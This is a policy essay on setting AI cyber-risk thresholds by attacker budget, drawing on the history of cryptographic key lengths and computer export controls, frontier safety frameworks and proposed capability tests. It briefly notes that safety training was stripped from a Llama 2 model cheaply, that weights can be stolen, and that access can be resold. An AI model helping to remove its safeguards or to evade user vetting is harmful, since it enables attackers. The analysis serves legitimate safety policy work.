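The release of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave the public Mythos-level abilities behind safeguards, so it offers a partial test of whether wider access leads to more attacks. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares Epoch AI and Ipsos polls from June and September and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

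This is some evidence against a sudden, large rise in attacks on individuals, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless. The comparison covers only about three months, and export controls kept Fable 5 offline for part of that time. GPT-5.5 had also been public since April, so the June poll was not a true baseline.

Polls can miss moderate changes too. If two polls each asked 1,000 people and about 20% reported an incident, the difference between the two results would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A rise from 20% to 23% could go undetected, although it would mean millions more victims in the US. A poll of individuals also provides little information about attacks on companies, and people may not learn for months that someone has stolen their data.

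Data on organisations look worse. Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, found 1,371 reports of cyber incidents between July and September, the most in any quarter. Beazley Security, which sells protection against cyberattacks, counted 38% more ransomware incidents that quarter than in the previous one (*Quarterly Threat Report*, 2026). Among ransomware cases where investigators could tell how the attack began, the share that started through an exposed service rose from 14% to 28%. We would expect this rise if AI were making flaws easier to exploit, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

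Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, compares several other series, which disagree:

| What the series counts | Period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims named on ransomware gangs' websites | January to September | Up about 40%, to 7,561 | Mostly omits victims who paid |
| Ransomware attacks recorded by the security company Forescout | January to June | Up 25%, to 4,544 | Ends before most public use of Fable 5 |
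| Attempted attacks per organisation each week | October | Up 32%, to 2,550 | Includes many automated scans that do no damage |
| Data-breach reports published by US authorities | January to June | Down 16%, to 5,429 | Only 21 states publish reports |

One attack can also distort the totals. A breach of the education platform Canvas appeared in only 15 official filings, although over 8,000 institutions use it. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, while the filings confirmed about 18,400. The breach would look minor in a count of incidents but would dominate the half-year's total in a count of exposed records.

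The number of ransomware victims grew about 1.4-fold in a year, much less than the 3.6-fold or 13-fold growth in capable actors in the illustration. The two aren't directly comparable, because most ransomware attacks don't need the newest AI. Several security experts told Stevenson that AI was making familiar methods cheaper and faster, and one pointed out that the attacker in a recent breach of FIFA seemed to have just pretended to be an employee. The cost of a frontier capability was probably never the main obstacle to such crimes.

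The number of reports that mention AI has grown faster. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. But AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases since 2023. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators and journalists looking harder for AI.

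These data all cover frequent, limited harms, so they can't show whether the fear of a rare catastrophe is justified. If a model created a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe, there would still be a 95% chance of none in the first six months.

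## How cryptography and computer export controls set their thresholds

Cryptographers and export-control officials both had to set thresholds while the price of computing fell. Cryptographers decide how long a secret key must be to withstand attackers with a given budget. US officials decided how powerful a computer had to be before its maker needed a licence to sell it to certain countries. Both made forecasts that are now old enough to check against what happened.

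### Matching key lengths to attackers' budgets

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. Unless attackers know a shortcut, they have to try one key after another, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) worked out what attackers with different budgets could do to DES, the US government's standard cipher, which had a 56-bit key.

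| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a DES key | Cost per key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | Almost nothing | Infeasible | None given | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 38 years | $5,000 | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | $5,000 | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | $38 | 60 bits |
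| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | $38 | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | $38 | 75 bits |

The cost per key falls so sharply because $300,000 is enough to pay for custom chips. But the $38 figure spreads the machine's price over all the keys it finds in three years of continuous use, and someone who wants a single key still has to buy the machine. An attack can therefore have a high upfront cost and a very low cost per use, as AI does when one company pays to train a model and others pay only to run it.

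Even the intelligence agency would need 70 days and $19 million to break a 75-bit key. Blaze and colleagues then added a margin for the falling price of computing. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13 times in 20 years, so a key that has to last that long needs 14 more bits. They recommended keys of at least 90 bits.

Cryptographers could plan for the richest attacker, without working out which attackers would want which data, because a long key is hardly more expensive to use than a short one. Most AI safeguards are far more expensive than longer keys, so rule-makers for AI have a stronger reason to ask who can afford an attack.

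### Lenstra and Verheul's method

Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), turned this approach into a formula. Users first choose the last year in which they would have trusted DES, which is 1982 by default. The effort needed to break DES becomes the standard, and it rises every year as computing gets cheaper and attackers' budgets grow. With computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months and budgets every ten years, the minimum length in year y is:

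bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

This gives 90 bits for 2026. RSA, a widely used system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes, needs much longer keys. Mathematicians had kept finding better ways to factor, so Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that the effort needed to factor a number would halve every 18 months even without faster computers. Their minimum for RSA in 2026 is 2,236 bits.

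"Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes" sets key lengths by the amount of computing an attack requires rather than the price of the attacker's equipment. A 1,024-bit RSA key was adequate until 2001 by the computing measure, but until 2009 by price. The paper prefers computing because price comparisons depend on subjective assumptions that change over time. An AI threshold based on affordable access would have to rely on such assumptions.

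Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that secret work was many years ahead of public work, so they did not treat the largest key that anyone had publicly broken as the limit of what attackers could do. After the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a design for a $1 million DES-cracking machine in 1993, someone offered him a similar machine that was already five years old for 85% of the price.

### DES, from an estimate to a machine

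Lenstra and Verheul list four estimates for a machine that finds DES keys. The last column below converts each to the price of a machine that would find a key in one day on average, assuming that halving the hardware doubles the time.

| Year | Machine | Price | Average time per key | Price for one key a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | First proposal | $20 million | 12 hours | $10 million |
| 1980 | Corrected proposal | $50 million | 2 days | $100 million |
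| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $146,000 |
| 1998 | The machine that someone built | $130,000 | 112 hours | $607,000 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built the 1998 machine. It was slower for its price than Wiener's design because it was small. According to Lenstra and Verheul, each doubling of the budget at that scale would have quadrupled the performance. The price fell about 165-fold between the corrected 1980 estimate and the 1998 machine. If prices fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's average rate for AI, the same drop would take two years instead of 18.

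The forecasts for DES were good. Under Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, a $1 million machine in 1993 would take about six hours to find a key, close to Wiener's figure of 3.5 hours. Blaze and colleagues expected that $10,000 of programmable chips would find a DES key in less than a week by about 2006. That year, German researchers built a machine for roughly that sum that took about nine days. Such forecasts were possible because nobody published a much better method than trying every key, so the price of computing determined the price of the attack.

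The US government was slow to act on good forecasts. NIST, the US standards agency, withdrew DES in 2005, 28 years after the first estimate of the cost of breaking it and seven years after a machine was built to do so. In practice, the government used something like an affordable-access threshold. Lenstra and Verheul thought DES was adequate for businesses until at least 1982, although the $50 million needed to break it in 1980 was "by no means an insurmountable obstacle for certain organizations". Anyone who used DES to keep secrets from a large intelligence agency may have had little protection from the start.

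### SHA-1 and the cost of a better method

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a 160-bit fingerprint. Attackers who can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, may get someone to sign a harmless file and then attach the signature to a harmful one. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, which was enough protection until 2013 according to Lenstra and Verheul's formula.

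In 2005, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues found an attack on SHA-1 that needed only about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than brute force. Under the same formula, their discovery moved the date until which SHA-1 offered adequate security from 2013 back to 1998, although the price of computing had not changed.

In 2012, a SHA-1 collision was still too expensive for anyone to demonstrate publicly. Jesse Walker of Intel estimated that year that one would cost $2.77 million, falling to about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Interpolating between his estimates gives about $280,000 for 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first public collision. They estimated that the main phase cost $110,000 to $560,000, depending on the price of renting the chips.

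In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin spent about $75,000 on a more useful kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins. They estimated that a simple collision then cost $11,000, compared with about $69,000 on Walker's trend. His forecast was roughly right for five years, then became too high because it allowed for cheaper chips but not for better methods.

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that users would replace a hash function once someone found a faster attack. NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010, but later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. The main web browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates until 2017. In 2022, NIST gave agencies until the end of 2030 to remove SHA-1 from everything else.

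### Who can break a 1,024-bit RSA key?

Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates the cost at about $400,000 for 4,900 days of work by a single AI chip. Lu's company, Cognition, used its coding agent Devin to build and run the software, which took about three weeks from the first prompt. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a larger number with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). That run took ten days and about 30 chip-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which would cost about $900,000 at the chip rental price used in the RSA-260 estimate.

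Both runs used the standard factoring method. AI wrote and tuned the software. According to the *Scenario-Based Evaluation*, this made the work roughly four to eight times faster in calendar time. The chips still had to do the same kind of calculation, so AI mainly reduced the skilled labour needed.

The standard formula for that method implies that factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 78 times as much work as factoring RSA-260. That would cost $31 million, close to the *Scenario-Based Evaluation*'s estimate of $30 million. On RAND's scale of attackers, only the most capable states would spend that much on one operation. But Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's remark that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of AI chips in data centres. Both can be true because a company with idle chips doesn't have to rent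 any. On 10,000 chips, the main calculation would take about five and a half weeks, although the final stage is harder to divide among many machines.

Renting chips may not be the cheapest way to break a key, either. *Cracking 1024 bit RSA keys* describes Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer's 2003 estimate that a special-purpose device costing about $10 million could break a 1024-bit RSA key in a year. If they were right, wealthy intelligence agencies could have been breaking selected keys for two decades, and the price of the first public break would be weak evidence of when the capability first became affordable.

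Schneier (2026) describes how researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without recovering the key, using 1,380 years of processor time over five months. The attack works only on signatures without the usual formatting, and the idea dates from 2007. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to forge signatures and to factor keys.

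The DeepMind result matters more for forecasting than the September records because it reduces the amount of calculation required. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview discovered attacks on two other systems, HAWK and a weakened version of the AES cipher, for about $100,000 each. Lenstra and Verheul expected methods to keep improving at their 1970 to 1999 pace. If AI makes discovering attacks cheap, that assumption may be too optimistic, and sudden losses of security like SHA-1's in 2005 may become more common.

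Longer RSA keys still have a large margin. The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* puts 2,048-bit keys about 100 billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

### From warning to retirement

| System | First serious warning | First public break | Official retirement in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977, a $20 million machine | 1997, by thousands of linked computers | 2005 |
| SHA-1 | 2005, a much faster method | 2017 | End of 2013 for new signatures, end of 2030 for everything |
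| 1,024-bit RSA keys | 2003, a $10 million device | None by factoring | End of 2013 for new signatures |

DES took 28 years to retire, 1,024-bit RSA keys about 10, and SHA-1 between 8 and 25. The deadlines for new signatures with SHA-1 and 1,024-bit RSA keys both came before anyone had publicly broken them. A reader commenting on Schneier's *768-bit Number Factored* (2010) noted that NIST had originally set the RSA deadline for the end of 2010. NIST extended the deadline once, but it kept to a fixed date rather than waiting for someone to factor a key. Government systems that followed the rule had long been using larger keys when AI agents helped set the records of 2026.

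The current minimum RSA key length is 2,048 bits for NIST until 2030 and 3,000 bits for BSI, the German security agency, as Giry (2020) lists in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*. A key must also stay secure for as long as the data it protects must stay secret because, as Eisele points out, someone can save an encrypted file today and read it years later, once they can break the key. Governments are therefore already preparing for large quantum computers, which could break RSA at any practical key length. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites a NIST draft that would discourage vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Mathematicians have known of the quantum threat since 1994, so users will have had about 40 years' notice by then.

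### Two bounds on a computer export limit

Officials who controlled exports of powerful computers could only try to keep the machines from countries such as China and Russia, since they had no defence like adding bits to a cryptographic key. Weapons designers in those countries might, for example, use the computers to simulate nuclear explosions. The officials measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a certain speed.

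*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) offered a way to choose the threshold speed for computer export controls. The follow-up study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), sets out three premises that must hold for the controls to make sense: some important military work is impossible, or possible only in a severely degraded form, without high-performance computers; some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to do that work; and the computers have features that make control practical.

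The third premise sets a lower bound for a useful limit. Officials can't track machines that are small, cheap and sold by thousands of dealers, so a limit below the speed of those machines burdens sellers without stopping buyers. The first premise sets an upper bound, because a limit above the speed that a military application needs leaves some machines fast enough for that application uncontrolled.

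US export law had a related test called foreign availability. Officials could lift a control if buyers could get goods of comparable quality from other countries in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Quantity mattered because a few foreign machines would not supply a whole weapons programme.

### The limit rises

Officials had trouble keeping up with the industry even before these studies. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), separate from the main panel's findings, described fixed limits as obsolete because computers had become so much faster, and suggested indexing the limit instead. The 1995 study provided much of the basis for the changes President Clinton announced that October. The table gives the main licensing limits for countries such as China and Russia.

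| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in just over six years. The first increase came after almost four years, and the next two followed within 13 months. In 1999, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that widely available computers had exceeded the 1995 levels.

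In 1998, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the 1995 decision and questioned whether the lower bound was as high as officials thought. It reported the conclusion that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffective, damage the credibility of export controls and burden an important industry. But GAO found too little evidence that such machines could not be controlled, and it criticised the government for not analysing how countries of concern might use them. By then, American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and Congress had required companies to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to countries of concern.

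The dispute shows a weakness of any threshold based on availability. Companies that want to sell have good data on what is already on the market and a reason to publish it, while evidence about what an adversary would do with a computer is scarce and often secret. The lower bound therefore tends to be better documented than the upper one, which makes it easier to argue for raising the limit than for keeping it.

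### When availability overtakes the applications

Suppose three military applications need computers of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 MTOPS. If machines of 7,000 MTOPS are on sale everywhere, export controls can no longer restrict the first application, but a limit between 7,000 and 10,000 can still restrict the other two. Once widely available machines reach 10,000, officials have to give up on the second application and raise the limit. Once those machines reach 20,000, no limit can be above the widely available level and still restrict any of the three applications. Raising the limit again would only keep the licensing system running.

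New applications could reopen the space between the bounds, since weapons designers can usually find a use for a faster computer, but the controls still wouldn't cover the old applications. A rising limit can appear to keep pace with technology while the controls stop covering one application after another.

Linking ordinary machines also made the lower bound harder to find. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. A buyer could purchase each part without a licence and assemble a system above the limit. But some calculations need very fast communication between processors, so a cluster's theoretical speed could overstate what it could do. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

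### What carries over to AI

The cryptographers' most useful idea for AI is to choose the attacker first and then add a margin for falling costs, but AI would need a much larger margin. Blaze and colleagues added 14 bits, which make an attack about 16,000 times more expensive, and expected this margin to last 20 years. If costs fell 13-fold a year, it would last less than four. Defenders against AI also have no equivalent of adding bits to a key, which costs them almost nothing and raises the attacker's costs by a known amount. A water utility, for example, has no single setting that would make its pumps a thousand times harder to hack.

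Dates fixed in advance are easier to copy. NIST's deadline for 1,024-bit RSA keys worked without a demonstrated break or a precise estimate of what one would cost, because the trend was clear and a replacement was ready. A government could likewise set a date by which utilities must replace old equipment. Experience with DES and SHA-1 suggests that it should expect delays of years, even where the replacement is only new software. Most forecasts of the gap between feasibility and affordable access for AI are shorter than those delays.

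The two bounds on computer exports also have counterparts in AI. The lower bound is what existing models can already do, and Anthropic's main argument against the Fable 5 controls relied on it. The upper bound is the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by about four to seven months, so a rule based on the lower bound might need revising twice a year, as the computer limits did in 2000. Once existing models pass the dangerous level, raising the threshold would only acknowledge that control has failed. A rule with two triggers would have a second stage for that situation, which the computer rules lacked.

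Computers were also easier to control than models because they are physical objects. Officials can count machines, inspect them and refuse to supply spare parts. If ten computers are exported by mistake, their number doesn't grow, and they fall further behind the newest machines every year. Under the foreign availability test, officials could consider whether foreign suppliers had enough machines to matter, but the supply of an open-weight model is unlimited once one copy is public. Nobody can count or recall the copies, and each becomes cheaper to run as chips improve. Officials can still count the chips, as they once counted supercomputers, but buyers can assemble a controlled capability from uncontrolled parts, as they could with computer clusters.

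## How thresholds are worded now and how cost could be written into them

Companies write most AI thresholds in terms such as "severe" harm and "acceptable" risk, so nobody can check them the way export officials could check a computer, by reading its speed from the specifications and comparing it with the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how clearly they defined the risk they would tolerate, and none reached 25%.

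### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model in September.

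Three laws also contain thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage.

| Threshold | Condition, in short | What triggers it | Does it mention cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Class of user helped | No |
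| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | Capability and class of user | The team has millions of dollars |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI can replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Capability or outcome | Yes, replacement must cost "within a factor of 5" |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Class of user helped | No |
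| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of important flaws | Capability | No |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Attacks on many hardened systems through unknown flaws without human help, or new attack strategies from only a goal | Capability | No |
| OpenAI, AI research | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Outcome | No |
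| Google DeepMind, weapons | Help for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds severe expected harm | Class of user and outcome | A level of resources, but no amount |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | Outcome | No |
| Google DeepMind, automated research | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Capability | Yes, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |
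| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Compute | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Outcome | Only the cost of the damage |

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Anterola and colleagues found that an earlier version of its policy listed hacking but left its threshold undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, although no threshold in its policy required it to. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in the same month, which led to extra safeguards and a programme for vetted users.

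Vague wording can also cover too much. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to refer to "significantly" helping certain attackers. In April, the company admitted that, read literally, this already described Opus 4.7 and many other models. By July, the threshold instead described AI that replaces scarce experts, measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines stop the thresholds from rising every time a competitor releases a better model. Google DeepMind does consider competitors' models later, when it decides whether a release's marginal risk is acceptable.

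Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research may be equivalent, though they are worded very differently. Anthropic's requires two years of normal progress in one year, which is one year of extra progress. OpenAI's requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, the company makes 15 months of progress in three, which is also one year extra.

When a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must reduce the risks before deploying it, and at Critical it must also do so during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI has since moved towards rules that require precautions without a capability test first showing that a model is dangerous. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing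 frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. But these rules apply to new models, so following them wouldn't reveal that an old capability had become cheap.

The EU's compute threshold has the same weakness. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about two years later. After that, developers could develop that capability without crossing the threshold. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting models into tiers with different access rules. Because the link between compute and capability changes over time, they would use compute only to set a model's minimum tier.

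SB 53 applies mainly to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety policy, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Most of what the state can enforce therefore depends on how the company words its policy, and a company that commits only to take "appropriate" measures is hard to fine.

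### Where cost already appears

The two explicit cost clauses both concern automated research. Suppose a company's researchers cost $500 million a year. Anthropic's wording seems to cover AI that could replace them for up to $2.5 billion, while Google DeepMind's would cover it only once it cost about as much as the researchers. If the price fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's average rate, it would drop from $2.5 billion to $500 million in about seven and a half months, so Anthropic's clause would apply that much earlier.

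Comparing the cost of AI with human salaries makes sense for research, because AI that cost a hundred times as much as the staff would speed up research very little. The comparison makes less sense for weapons or hacking, because a terrorist group that can't persuade any virologist to join may be willing to pay more for AI than a virologist earns. For misuse, the cost of the AI should be compared with the attacker's budget, as in the company threshold that specifies $1 million of computing for an undergraduate-level attacker.

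Google DeepMind also uses attackers' resources to decide how well to protect a model. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to match RAND's OC3 groups, such as crime syndicates, at stealing weights. It therefore recommends a middling level of security for the weapons threshold. Google DeepMind overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief sells or publishes the weights, after which amateurs could use them too.

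### Why a threshold needs a budget

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical cyber threshold can, "with the right tools and access", discover new flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. A tester can't tell from this whether to spend $1,000 or $1 million before concluding that a model can't do it.

Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on the budget used to test it. In AISI's simulated company attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, so a model that completed 10 of the 32 steps with the smaller budget could complete about 16 with the larger one. AISI found no plateau, so a still larger budget might take it further. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold without a stated budget is too permissive, because a model can pass the test and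 still be dangerous when used by someone who spends more. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. It tries to use "appropriate" amounts of computing in its tests but doesn't state an amount.

The number of attempts allowed also matters. Most of the cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected score a model on a single attempt, but Anthropic's smart contract test allows eight and OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16. One company could therefore accurately report that such a model usually fails and another that it usually succeeds, depending on how many attempts each allows.

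Spending also makes real-world results harder to interpret. Large software makers disclosed a much larger number of serious flaws after Mythos Preview appeared, but Epoch AI notes that part of the increase may be due to the free use Anthropic was giving its partners. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain.

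A regulator would need to know whether the result came from a better model or from more spending. Restricting a better model keeps a new ability from attackers. But if the spending explains the result, a well-funded attacker could do the same with models that are already public, and fixing the flaws is more urgent than restricting the model.

### A test floor with a fixed budget

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for hacking that every company would share. Testers would run a model on AISI's 32-step attack with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. They would fix in advance the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of its work. The model would cross the threshold if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. Higher levels would cover finding flaws without human help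 and breaking into well-defended systems.

GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit this result, runs from about 2.5% to 56%. If the true rate were at the low end, the model would have had only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least twice, and if it were at the high end, about the same chance of succeeding at most twice.

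| Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate | Model with this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.31 | Opus 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.003 to 0.45 | None |
| 2 | 0.03 to 0.56 | GPT-5.5 |
| 3 | 0.07 to 0.65 | Mythos Preview, in an earlier evaluation |
| 6 | 0.26 to 0.88 | Mythos Preview |

Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have required stronger safeguards in April, regardless of their developers' policies. The rule also doesn't rely on the paper's uncertain estimates of expected harm. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first success was a real change.

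However, the confidence interval does less than the paper suggests to keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt, because its lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. In practice, the rule is "at least one success", so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% would cross the threshold in about 10% of tests with ten attempts and 63% of tests with a hundred. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would solve this, since a model would then need three successes in ten attempts. The paper avoids a figure like this because someone would have to justify it.

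Ten attempts are also too few to show that a model is safe. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of 31%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row. At the token price RAND cited in 2024, 59 attempts would cost less than $30,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

No comparable floor exists for biology. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers a whole biological attack, that other researchers have validated, and that models haven't already mastered. For a future standard, they suggest asking experts to estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack. The threshold might apply if AI could plausibly double the overall chance of success, as long as the improvement came at the stages that now hold attackers back, such as obtaining and delivering the pathogen.

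### Illustration: a ladder of budgets

A capability test can set the model's budget in tokens or in dollars. If the budget is always 100 million tokens, a given model's expected result never changes, so the test measures whether the capability exists. A budget of $1,000 turns the same test into an access trigger, because an unchanged model can cross the threshold when tokens become cheaper.

A regulator could combine several budgets in a ladder. The illustrative ladder below applies RAND's attacker categories to the invented break-in at a water utility. Anterola and colleagues adapted those categories into five attacker tiers, but they don't propose this ladder.

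| Attacker | Budget for the attack | Cost of ten full-budget tests | What crossing the threshold could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable states | $1 billion | $10 billion | The strongest available security for the weights, based on a forecast |
| Leading cyber institutions | $10 million | $100 million | A warning to governments |
| Crime syndicates | $1 million | $10 million | Vetted users only, no open weights and early access for utilities |
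| Lone professionals | $10,000 | $100,000 | Defences in place at the largest utilities |
| Amateurs | $1,000 | $10,000 | Defences in place at every utility |

Few developers would pay for full tests at the largest budgets. They could instead test at several smaller budgets and extrapolate, since success rates have risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of the tokens used. Nobody knows how far that trend continues, so a cautious rule would use the upper end of the forecast.

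An attacker can also split the money across several attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of success. An amateur can afford only one, but a professional can afford ten, which gives a 65% chance that at least one works. If the rule required a 50% chance, the model would have crossed the threshold for professionals but not for amateurs. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert the utility. If the utility disconnected its controls after the first failure, the professional might do better to spend the whole $10,000 on one long attempt. The rule therefore has to specify whether testers may count repeated attempts.

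Testers should first subtract the attacker's other costs, so $500 of equipment would leave an amateur only $500 for AI.

### Monitoring access

A threshold defined by feasibility requires testing mainly when a developer has a new model. One defined by affordable access also requires someone to keep checking what attackers can obtain and at what price.

| What to monitor | How to measure it | Who could do it | Main difficulty |
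|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of a success | Repeat the fixed test on the cheapest new models | AISI, CAISI or research groups such as Epoch AI | Attackers may have cheaper methods that nobody has published |
| Open-weight models | Test them with their safety training removed | AISI and CAISI, before release if possible | Users may improve the model later |
| Vetting of users | Count how often false identities, stolen accounts and prohibited requests get through | Auditors with access to company records | The data are private |
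| Theft of weights | Inspect security and investigate break-ins | Security agencies and specialist auditors | A thief may leave no trace |

Testing an open model as released would understate the danger. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200 of computing. With a restricted model, a customer who passes the checks might resell access to someone who wouldn't. Anterola and colleagues list such indirect purchases among the things auditors should examine.

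Toh and Jain describe three ways to decide who assesses a model. Developers can assess their own models, which is fast but leaves the result unverified. Lawmakers can write a fixed limit, which has more authority but is slow and imprecise. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body such as a national AI safety institute.

Some outside assessors already work inside a company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could check user vetting and security, but they see only one company's models. The lowest price of a capability depends on the whole market, so a public institute is better placed to track it.

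Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which may not be often enough for a threshold that depends on cost. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall by almost half in three months and by 72% in six.

The larger obstacle is enforcement. Anterola and colleagues conclude that outsiders could already verify much of their hacking threshold, but that no organisation has the power to make every company comply. SB 53 lets California punish a company for breaking its own policy, but not for falling short of a common standard. Anterola and colleagues think the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, or a successor to SB 53, could make such a standard enforceable.

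### Budgets go stale

A fixed token budget becomes easier for attackers to afford every year. At the price RAND cited, 100 million tokens cost just under $500. If the price fell by 40% a year, they would cost about $180 two years later. Newer models also tend to do more with each token. A test meant to represent a serious attacker could therefore come to represent a hobbyist, and a model judged safe on that test might still be dangerous with a more realistic budget.

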